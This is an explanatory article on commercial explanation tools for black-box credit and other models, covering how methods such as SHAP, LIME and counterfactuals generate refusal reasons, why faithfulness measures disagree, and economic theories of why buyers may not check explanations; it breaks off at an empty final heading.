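# Market incentives for plausible but unfaithful explanations in commercial AI products

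## What does an AI explanation tool do, and when is its output faithful?

Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for telling people why an AI model produced a particular output. These methods are needed for black-box models, whose workings are too complex or too secret for their users to follow. Most explanation tools leave the model unchanged and use a separate method to produce an account of its decision afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates the field's rise to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began funding such methods and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. Many companies then came to treat explanation as a matter of compliance, and companies now buy explanation software much as they buy accounting software. But an explanation can convince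 its reader and still misstate what the model did.

### From the model to the letter

Suppose a woman in the United States applies for a credit card. The lender's model estimates from her credit file that she has a 17% chance of defaulting. The lender refuses anyone above 15%, so it refuses her, and US law requires it to send her an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. The model outputs only the probability, so the lender needs an explanation tool to produce the reasons.

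FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit drew up in discussion with large banks, describes how lenders usually generate the reasons in a refusal letter. Before launch, the lender chooses an explanation method and a reference group of applicants for comparison, and assigns each of the model's inputs to a reason. For each refusal, the tool calculates how much each input contributed to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference group's. It then adds up the contributions for each reason and passes the four or five reasons with the largest totals to the letter.

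Adding up the contributions of related inputs can change the reasons an applicant is given. In FinRegLab's example, the applicant's four largest contributions all come from counts of late card payments (0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15), and four other inputs follow at 0.1 each. A letter listing the top four inputs would cite late payments four times. After grouping, late payments total 0.7 and heavy card use 0.2, while unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy have 0.1 each, so the letter gives the applicant four different reasons.

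The explanation that a rejected credit applicant receives is very short. The sample letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), offer phrases such as "Limited credit experience" and "Length of employment". A lender may not choose the nearest phrase if the model used some other factor. But it need not explain how a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" when the problem was that the residence was too short.

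Three parties have a stake in that letter. The vendor sells the tool. *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from the vendor Zest AI, describes the firm's methods for helping creditors produce reasons for refusals. The buyer is the lender, which pays for the tool and owes the applicant the notice. Some lenders build everything themselves, but lenders may also draw on outside vendors' experience and systems, according to a FinRegLab factsheet (2026). The recipient is the applicant. She pays the vendor nothing and has no say in which tool the lender picks, but she will use its output to decide whether to dispute an entry in her file, pay down a card or give up. The lender relies on the output more narrowly, since it needs reasons it can send to her and show an examiner. Similarly, when a hospital buys image-reading software for its radiologists, the hospital is the buyer and the radiologists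 are the recipients.

### How the methods produce their output

The oldest kind of explanation tool is the surrogate model. An analyst trains a simple model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, to reproduce the black box's outputs, and then explains the simple model in place of the complex one. Some lenders tried this early on. But a surrogate can agree with the original model on nearly every applicant while using different inputs. FinRegLab reports wide agreement today that surrogates cannot accurately measure how much each variable counts in the original, and it advises against using them for denial letters.

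LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), applies the same idea to one decision at a time. The program divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing, and runs every copy through the black box. Then it fits a linear formula that predicts the black box's outputs from the parts present, giving more weight to copies close to the original and using only a handful of parts. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. For a model that diagnoses flu, a doctor might see that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

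There may be no faithful linear formula if the black box behaves very irregularly even close to the case being explained, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same applicant can also give different formulas. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out patches at random, records the model's score for each altered copy, and highlights the patches that raised the score. The result is a saliency map, an image overlay marking the regions that supposedly drove the output. Other saliency methods use the network's derivatives instead of altered copies. They calculate how quickly the score would change with a slight change in each pixel and colour the most sensitive areas.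 Grad-CAM, a popular variant, works from a late layer of the network and gives a coarser, smoother map. Overlays can only mark locations, which limits what they can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches could show the reason.

Lenders have increasingly adopted SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that, among explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The numbers must sum to the model's output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's number must not fall if a change to the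 model leaves its contribution equal or larger in every combination of the other inputs.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapts the calculation to refused credit at the bank Wells Fargo. The method compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, and divides the difference in predicted default among the model's inputs. For example, a model might have two inputs, length of credit history and card use. At the reference profile, with a long history and low card use, predicted default is 5%. A short history alone raises it to 7%, high card use alone to 11%, and both together, as for the refused applicant, to 17%. To divide the 12-point increase between the two inputs, the method changes the reference profile into the applicant's profile one input at a time, in every possible order,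 and averages what each input adds.

| Order of change | Added by history | Added by card use |
|---|---|---|
| History first | 7 − 5 = 2 | 17 − 7 = 10 |
| Card use first | 17 − 11 = 6 | 11 − 5 = 6 |
| Average | 4 | 8 |

So history gets 4 points and card use gets 8, which add up to the total of 12. A short history alone adds 2 points, and high card use alone adds 6. The other 4 appear only when both are present, and the averaging splits them equally. Nair and colleagues prefer to work in log-odds, a rescaling of probability in which credit models are often simpler, though they note that probabilities also work. With these figures, switching to log-odds only changes history's share from 33% to about 32%.

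With real models, an exact calculation requires running the model on every combination of inputs, or about a million runs per applicant for 20 inputs, so software usually approximates. One common approximation assumes that the inputs vary independently. This is rarely true of credit data, since people with high balances also tend to have high card use. Nair and colleagues recommend treating closely related inputs as one.

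Even a perfect calculation depends on the reference the lender chooses. Suppose the lender had instead chosen an approved applicant at 7% who also has a short history. The gap is now 10 points, and because both people have the same history, the calculation assigns all 10 to card use. "Limited credit experience" disappears from the letter, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the general point that when contributions add up exactly, they account for the chosen comparison but cannot show that the lender chose the right one. According to FinRegLab, many lenders use approved applicants as the reference and some use all applicants, while many SHAP programs default to a random sample of the development data.

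Because Shapley values split joint effects equally, a letter can also omit the reason most useful to the applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, with effects measured in log-odds. A short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and high card use, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high card use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason would. If the card balance is a clerical error, nothing in the letter prompts the applicant to check it.

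Counterfactual explanations avoid the sharing-out altogether. An applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have got her the loan. The example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who compute such statements by search. The program holds the model f fixed and alters a copy x′ of the applicant's data x so as to minimise

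λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score she would have needed and d measures how far the copy has moved from the real person. The program raises λ until the copy scores close enough to y′. For d, the three recommend adding up the changes after dividing each by how much that input typically varies, because this tends to leave most inputs untouched and gives a short sentence at the end.

If the search succeeds, the explanation is true of the model, but it gives only one way to get a different result. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. For two Black students, the smallest change that produced an average score included becoming white, while for three white students it involved only the test result. The same model scored all five students, but someone who read only the white students'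 explanations would not have learned that it used race.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All these methods produce something that looks like a reason. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which readers easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, which some sources call fidelity, is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues define a faithful explanation slightly more modestly, as one that accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, so they don't have to decide what counts as reasoning in a machine.

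The refused applicant's case shows how an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the lender's model relies heavily on her postcode and doesn't use credit history. Many people in her area have short credit histories, so postcode and credit history are correlated in the data. The vendor's tool fits a surrogate model that doesn't have postcode as an input. Short credit history predicts refusals by the lender's model fairly well, so the letter gives "Limited credit experience" as the reason.

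The reason is highly plausible because lenders do care about credit history, hers looks thin, and the phrase is on the regulator's own sample form. She checks her file and finds that the credit bureau has left out ten years of accounts. After a long dispute, she gets the bureau to correct the file and applies again. The model again returns 17%. A different postcode would have changed the score, but she can't tell that from the letter.

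The simplest perturbation test is to change the input given as the reason and run the model again. FinRegLab describes a version for lenders, who can replace the values behind a reason with those of a strong applicant and see whether the score improves and the reason moves down the list. A single unchanged score does not prove that a factor is irrelevant. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, a model might apply a penalty if either of two factors is bad, so if both are bad, improving one leaves the penalty in place even though both count. In the postcode case, the score would stay the same for every applicant, whatever else was in the file. It is difficult to turn this kind of check into a formal measure of faithfulness.

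Readers need a test to tell whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Even if users make better decisions with explanations than without, that does not show the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked. They worry most about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation and takes that explanation for the model's real reasons.

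An explanation can mislead without anyone lying. In the postcode story, the vendor used a standard technique, the lender forwarded the result, and the surrogate's numbers accurately described the surrogate. LIME's random copies and SHAP's independence assumption can also mislead, and so can the final wording. FinRegLab notes that models often predict the lowest risk at moderate card use, with higher risk above and below that level. "Credit usage too high" is then false for an applicant who lost points for using her cards too little, even if the tool correctly identified card use as the cause.

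Researchers disagree about how faithful a post-hoc explanation can be. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a stand-in wholly faithful to the original would make the black box an ordinary readable model, so any stand-in must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, but conclude that researchers should ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs, instead of demanding a yes or no. Their position seems more useful for a denial letter, which has to explain one refusal correctly. A sound counterfactual, for example, can do that without reproducing the whole model.

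A faithful explanation may also be nearly unreadable. The small network that Wachter and colleagues trained on data about law students has 941 weights. A printout of them would describe the network perfectly but be useless to a student. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly note that when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, nobody could understand the reason for it, even if they could see every weight. Explanation tools therefore shorten their output, to ten words or four reasons for example, and somebody has to decide what to leave out. A lender can avoid much of this problem by using an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough to read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable should be tested like any other. They cite attention weights, the numbers a language model assigns to the words in its input, which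 researchers treated as readable explanations until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

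## How can faithfulness be measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Most formal measures of faithfulness score an explanation using the perturbation test, in which a tester changes some inputs and runs the model again. The measures differ in which inputs the tester changes and which of the model's responses count in the explanation's favour, so the same explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another.

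### Three measures

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure called infidelity for feature attributions, the explanations that give each input a number. It treats those numbers as a forecast of how the model's score will move when the inputs change, and averages the squared error of the forecast:

infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

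Here x is the list of the applicant's inputs, and s(x) is the model's score for her, with higher scores favouring the decision being explained. The explanation φ gives a number for each unit of each input. The perturbation I lists how much the tester subtracts from each input, so x − I is the list of altered inputs. The product φ · I multiplies each input's number by the amount subtracted and adds up the results. Suppose an explanation assigns 0.3 to each missed payment and the tester removes two of them, so the predicted fall in the score is 0.6. If the score actually falls by 0.5, the squared error is 0.01, where zero would be a perfect result.

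Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to rationales, which pick out part of the input without weighing the parts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for text classifiers:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

R is the rationale, for example the words a tool highlights in a film review, and s is the probability the model gives to its original answer. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability that a review is negative. If that probability is 90% when the model sees only the highlighted words, sufficiency is 0.05. A low score is good because it means the words were nearly enough to produce the answer. If the probability is 40% when those words are removed from the review, comprehensiveness is 0.55, and a high score is good because it means the answer depended on them. A tester can also apply both measures to feature attributions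 by treating the inputs with the largest attribution scores as the rationale, but must then choose how many to include.

### How they come to conflict

A model might refuse any applicant with a past bankruptcy or a recent default, with a refusal scored as 1 and an approval as 0. One applicant has both, but her refusal letter mentions only the bankruptcy. This explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score of 1 − 1 = 0, because the model would still refuse her based on the bankruptcy alone. It also gets the worst comprehensiveness score this model allows, again 1 − 1 = 0, because without the bankruptcy the model would still refuse her for the default. A good rationale would get a comprehensiveness score of 1.

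Both results are correct, because the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal but the refusal did not depend on it. A letter that mentioned both grounds would score well on both measures, but there is not always room to list every ground. If any one of ten grounds was enough for the model to refuse and all ten applied to the applicant, every letter with four reasons would score zero for comprehensiveness.

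How well an explanation of a given model does on infidelity depends on the perturbation used. If the tester removes one ground at a time, the model's score doesn't change, so the best explanation assigns zero to both the bankruptcy and the default. If the tester removes both together, the score falls by 1. An explanation that assigns half to each, as Shapley values do, then matches the fall exactly, while the pair of zeros accounts for none of it. Yeh and colleagues prove that several popular methods are each optimal under some perturbation. Gradients, for instance, are optimal for tiny changes to single inputs, and Shapley values are optimal for a particular random mix of deletions. A vendor could therefore pick a test on which its own method is guaranteed to do best.

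Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can conflict at once. They construct a model with four inputs and a score of 20, and compare three explanations of that score. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they use the two inputs with the largest numbers as the rationale.

| Numbers given to inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
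|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes first on one measure.

The measures conflict in the same way on trained models. DeYoung and colleagues tested explanations on seven text datasets. Gradients scored better than attention weights on comprehensiveness in all seven, but attention weights scored better on sufficiency in five. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two measures of language models' written explanations disagreed on about 48% of the test questions in one dataset.

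Measures also disagree on tables of numbers, the kind of data credit models use. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at the bank Capital One found little agreement among three measures across several public datasets (*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, 2023). Small choices also changed the results of a single measure. On data about spam emails, one explanation ranked first when the tester disturbed up to 11 of the top inputs, another from 12 to 41, and a third beyond that. When the tester disturbed inputs with one kind of random noise, the measure even ranked random numbers above a real explanation.

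### No answer key, and applicants who cannot exist

Researchers usually don't know the true reason for each output, so they can't tell which measure is right. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) calls this a main challenge in comparing measures. The correct explanation is known for some simple models, such as linear models, where each input's effect is its value times its coefficient. Barr and colleagues took correct explanations for a linear model and shuffled a growing share of them among the cases, which made the set steadily less faithful. Scores on only one of their three measures worsened steadily as that share grew.

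For other models, researchers can at least check whether a measure separates real explanations from random ones. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. In practice, the less faithful explanation is a random one. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness had higher diagnosticity than the other measures compared. But this is a weak test, because a measure that detects random explanations may still miss slightly misleading ones.

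Deleting inputs can also create impossible records. A credit card's utilisation is its balance divided by its limit. If a tester cuts an applicant's utilisation from 90% to 20% but leaves her balance at $9,000 and her limit at $10,000, no real applicant could match the new record. The training data contained no such record, and Nair and colleagues warn that a fitted model is unreliable outside the range of its data. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* replaces balance, limit and utilisation together to avoid this, though it does not check that the new values fit the rest of the record.

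When the score falls after a deletion, the tester can't be sure whether the model lost information it relied on or reacted to a strange input. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), people expect an explanation to reflect how the model learned to treat the evidence, and the model's response to inputs unlike its training data can violate that expectation.

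With images, the tester has to fill the deleted area with, for example, grey, blur or noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking changed with the filling. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, where zeros favour one group of methods and random noise favours another. The fillings that removed more of the information also made the images less like the training data. They reduced this trade-off with a new filling computed from the model itself.

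### An incomplete requirement

Better fillings would not settle the bankruptcy case, where the deletion is perfectly realistic. Shanklin and colleagues argue that conflicts of that kind come from the idea of faithfulness itself. They write measures in one general form:

Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; s)

where e is the explanation. The distribution ν fixes the comparisons: which altered inputs ω the tester tries, and how often. The assessment rule ℓ fixes which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule A combines the assessments into one number. They rebuild eight published measures in this form, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

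| Measure | What the tester does | What favours the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Applies chosen perturbations | The score moves as the attributions predict |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random groups of inputs | The score falls further for groups with larger attributions |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the rationale | The score falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Disturbs inputs in order, top-ranked first | The score falls early |
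| Prediction gap on important features | Disturbs the top-ranked inputs | The score moves, up or down |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the rationale | The score stays high |
| Insertion | Restores pixels to a blurred image, top-ranked first | The score recovers early |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Disturbs all the other inputs | The score stays put |

Faithfulness correlation aggregates by correlation, and the other seven take an average.

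Shanklin and colleagues think the eight measures disagree because they define different things. They don't attribute the disagreement to rival ideas of faithfulness, like those people hold about fairness, or to measurement error. All eight measures judge an explanation by the model's scores, so they share a standard of accuracy. The rebuilt versions also match the originals exactly, which rules out measurement error.

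They argue that the claim an explanation makes is still undefined. "Bankruptcy" in a refusal letter can mean that the refusal depended on the bankruptcy, or that the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal. A list of numbers can be a forecast, a ranking, or just a way of picking the top four. Nobody can judge an explanation's accuracy without a definite claim, so the claim has to come from the setting in which people use the explanation.

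The eight measures give the argument less support than they appear to. They all judge explanations by the model's scores because the general form admits only measures that do. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation would reject all eight, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied. But the point about unstated claims doesn't depend on the general form, and the bankruptcy letter is a clear example of it.

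### The Wells Fargo procedure

Shanklin and colleagues use as their test case the Shapley procedure for choosing denial reasons that Nair and colleagues proposed at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. Picking the factors with the largest Shapley shares is equivalent to choosing the letter that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore contains a measure of faithfulness, though its designers never presented it as one. Shanklin and colleagues ask whether that measure is justified for refusal letters, given what the letter explains, what the rules require, and what the letter is for.

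All three considerations suggest choosing a reference profile close to the approval line. The letter explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her, one of the regulator's example methods uses applicants at or just above the passing score, and the applicant needs to learn where she fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but the worked example by Nair and colleagues uses a profile with a predicted default risk of 1.6%, even though the lender in the example approves anyone up to 25%.

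Limiting the comparison to applicants who narrowly passed leaves fewer possible comparison groups, but the choice among them can still change the leading reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* simulates an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53% credit utilisation. Delinquency is the leading reason when she is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. Her use of revolving credit becomes the leading reason when she is compared with those who narrowly passed with delinquency records more like hers, and whose utilisation averages 27%.

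The treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. In the earlier four-factor example, a short credit history and heavy card use raise the score only when both are present, so each gets half of their joint effect.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in score if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

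Ranking by share puts late payments and inquiries in a two-reason letter, while ranking by the right-hand column would put the other two there. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but the letter does not have to state how much each reason counted, so the rules do not require this division. An applicant looking for errors in her file would find the second ranking more useful. Shanklin and colleagues nevertheless decline to recommend it, because in a case like bankruptcy-or-default it would give both factors zero. They conclude that anyone who defends the Shapley ranking has to explain why fair division should decide which reasons the applicant sees.

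Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank different letters highest in this example. Together, the four factors add 9.5 to the score. Keeping only late payments and inquiries, the pair in the bank's letter, would preserve 5.5 of that, more than any other pair, so the letter has the best possible sufficiency. Removing that pair lowers the score by 5.5, but removing late payments and heavy card use would lower it by 7, so a letter naming those two would have better comprehensiveness. The bank and a critic of its letter could each cite a published measure to support their position.

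### What a buyer needs

To run such tests, a buyer must be able to put altered inputs through the model. Yeh and colleagues assume only black-box access, so the buyer does not need the code or the weights. A lender that built its own model already has this access, but one that buys scores from a vendor needs the vendor to score invented applicants as well as real ones.

Measuring both sufficiency and comprehensiveness takes only three model runs per explanation, so checking 1,000 refusals takes about 3,000 runs. Producing the explanations can take far more. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, each reference requires 64 runs and each simulated applicant has 50 references, so one applicant takes 3,200 runs.

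The buyer also needs a sample of real cases with the explanations that recipients got, and enough other records to supply realistic replacement values. A simple linear model is useful too, because the buyer can run the tool on it and compare the explanation with the known answer. The buyer also needs staff who can write the test and recognise an applicant who could not exist. Large banks have such staff, and Capital One has published the code for its own experiments with one kind of perturbation test, but a small lender may have nobody who could run it.

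Choosing the measure may be the hardest part. The buyer has to decide what its explanations claim, what replaces a deleted input and how many inputs count as the explanation, preferably before seeing any results. Even specialists find it difficult to check explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and the survey was not designed to study buyers of commercial tools, who may well know less.

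### Does disagreement excuse not testing?

A single faithfulness score means little unless it is reported with the perturbation, the replacement values and the number of inputs used to compute it. A vendor can choose all of these to suit its product, so a buyer has some reason to doubt that tests which contradict each other are worth running.

But the hardest conflicts above are between explanations that each get something right about the model. The bankruptcy, for example, really was a ground for refusal. The earlier letter blamed a short credit history when the model used postcode and ignored credit history, and a buyer can reject it without choosing between the measures because it fails all of them. Improving the history doesn't change the score, so comprehensiveness is zero. Keeping the history and giving the applicant an approved person's values for everything else lowers the score enough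 for approval, so sufficiency is very poor. An attribution that gives credit history a large number wrongly predicts that improving the history will lower the score.

Real explanations can also seem plausible without being faithful. In one of the datasets that DeYoung and colleagues used, a model reads reports of clinical trials and judges whether a treatment had an effect. Attention weights scored 0.51 for matching the passages that human annotators had marked, while every other method scored below 0.02. A buyer who judged the explanations by reading them would have picked attention weights, even though they were no better than random weights on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. The model performed poorly, which tends to shrink all such differences, but gradients clearly beat random weights on both measures, so the test could still tell explanations apart.

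Large differences between explanation methods also tend to show up on both measures. LIME beat gradients and attention weights on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness in six of the seven datasets, even though the two measures often ranked gradients and attention differently.

Random explanations are therefore a useful minimum standard. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares SHAP with random attributions. SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.6 on house prices and about 0.3 on wine quality, while random attributions had roughly zero. Since a single measure can be misleading, as the spam data showed, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several and reporting where they disagree. A buyer that follows this advice can reject a tool that does no better than random on any of the measures, or that explains a linear model incorrectly, without first deciding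 what faithfulness means. A tool that passes may still put the less useful reasons in the letter, as in the example with four factors, and in that case the lender has to decide what the letter is for.

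## Why might a company buy explanations without checking them?

A lender that could test its explanation tool may decide not to, because testing costs money and a false reason mostly hurts the refused applicant. Economists and sociologists developed most of the relevant theory decades before anyone sold such tools, by studying used cars, repair shops, schools and personnel offices. Their theories explain why a company might buy explanations without checking them, but can't show that companies do.

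### Quality the buyer cannot see

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars as his example. Owners have learned whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, and the cars left on sale are worse on average. In his worked example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls, owners keep more of the better cars, so the average car is still worth less to a buyer than its price. No car sells at any price, although a sale could have left both sides better off.

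A vendor of faithful explanations is like the owner of a good car. Its tool may cost more to build, a buyer can't see the difference in a demonstration, and a rival can make the same claims for a cheaper product. Akerlof adds that when buyers judge quality by the market average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. A single vendor therefore gains little by improving.

But explanation tools differ from used cars. Akerlof's sellers know the quality of their cars, whereas a vendor may never have tested its own tool. A good car is also good for whoever buys it, while a tool that explains one lender's model accurately may do badly on another's. People who buy a bad car usually find out, but a lender could send false reasons for years without any visible problem.

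*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. By contrast, shoppers can inspect clothes before buying and learn about a wine by drinking it, two examples from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). A driver whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part, which makes the repair a credence good. Similarly, a lender that reads "Limited credit experience" in a letter before sending it doesn't know whether that was the real reason for the decision. But because the definition depends on the cost of judging, the same explanation tool can be a credence good for a small lender and not for a large bank with its own researchers.

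Most later theory concerns experts who both diagnose a problem and sell the solution. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways such experts can cheat a customer: doing too little, doing too much, and charging for work not done. The theory fits explanation tools badly in one respect, because its typical customer doesn't know what she needs, while a lender knows it needs the true reasons but can't see whether it got them. Drivers who can't tell whether a part was replaced ask the mechanic for the old one, and a lender could use a perturbation test as a similar check.

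Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep experts honest under three conditions. The most relevant here is that customers can either verify what they received or hold the expert liable for inadequate work. The other two are that customers are alike and that going to a second expert after a diagnosis is costly. In Chiu and Karni's (2020) *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, customers can't assess the service they need before or after buying it, and some fraud always persists. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that results in this field depend heavily on such assumptions. They also cite some evidence that informed customers get different treatment. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative.

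### A model with invented figures

A small example with invented figures can show when a lender would pay for accuracy. The lender has to choose between two tools, and the faithful one costs $200,000 a year more. Each year there is some chance that a regulator or court will test the reasons in its letters, and the fine for false reasons is $5 million. The faithful tool cuts the chance of failing such a test by 80 percentage points, say from 90% to 10%. The expected saving each year is

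chance of a test × 0.8 × $5 million

If a lender has a 1% chance of being tested, the faithful tool saves it $40,000 in expected fines, far less than the tool costs. The tool breaks even when the chance is 5%. A regulator that could test only 1% of lenders a year would need a fine of $25 million for the tool to break even.

The 80-point figure assumes that the test distinguishes faithful tools from unfaithful ones fairly well. Published measures of faithfulness give conflicting results, so the test might fail a faithful tool or pass an unfaithful one. If the faithful tool reduced the chance of failure by only 40 points, the lender would break even at 10%.

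| Chance of a test each year | Saving with an 80-point cut | Saving with a 40-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 5% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $400,000 | $200,000 |

Now suppose the lender can't tell which tool is faithful. It values faithfulness at $300,000 a year, as it would if its chance of facing a test were 7.5%. Several vendors claim to sell faithful tools, but the lender thinks only 40% of these claims are true, so it will pay at most 0.4 × $300,000, or $120,000, extra. The faithful vendor needs an extra $200,000 to cover its costs, so it leaves the market, even though the lender would have paid that much for a tool it knew to be faithful. The other vendors don't have these costs and can keep charging for the claim until buyers stop believing it. The faithful vendor could have stayed if buyers had thought at least two-thirds of the claims were true.

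A reliable test costing $50,000 makes the sale possible again. The lender can now pay up to $250,000 extra for a tool that passes, which is more than the vendor needs. But the sale is only possible if the lender doesn't have to test many bad tools first. If it picks vendors at random and 40% of their tools are faithful, it will need 2.5 tests on average to find a faithful one. Those tests would cost $125,000, leaving $175,000 for the vendor, which is too little. The lender could instead make vendors pay for any test they fail. That would deter vendors who know their tools are unfaithful, but not those who mistakenly think their tools are faithful.

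### What formal models have covered

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models how two firms that compete on price, quality and explanations respond to rules about explanations. The model assumes that explanations are free to produce and that customers prefer more of them, such as a lender explaining six of the eight factors in an applicant's score rather than two. In the model, an optional standard lets firms differ in what they explain and so avoid a price war, and a mandatory standard sometimes has no advantage over it. Requiring full explanations can leave both the firms and their customers worse off.

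One model of two competing firms suggests that the market may give them little reason to explain their decisions. If customers choose mainly by quality, the firms' prices and profits are the same whether both explain their decisions or neither does. The model offers little evidence about accuracy because it contains no false explanations. It also assumes that every customer buys from one of the two firms, whereas a refused applicant buys nothing. She can count the reasons in her refusal letter but can't tell whether they are true.

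Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a regulator who oversees a lender with different aims. The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model and sees only a simple summary based on a few variables. The lender can build whatever model it prefers as long as that summary is acceptable. The paper shows that a summary of the model's average behaviour, which many explanation tools aim to give, is generally inefficient. The regulator does better with a summary that focuses on where its interests differ from the lender's.

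They tested this on credit bureau data, with a training set of more than 200,000 borrowers. With no constraint, the simulated lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. A regulator using the general summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and one using the targeted summary reduced it almost to zero. So even a narrow check can change what a lender does if it targets the right thing. But the regulator in this model always receives a true but incomplete summary, while a real lender might supply a false one.

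### Compliance for show

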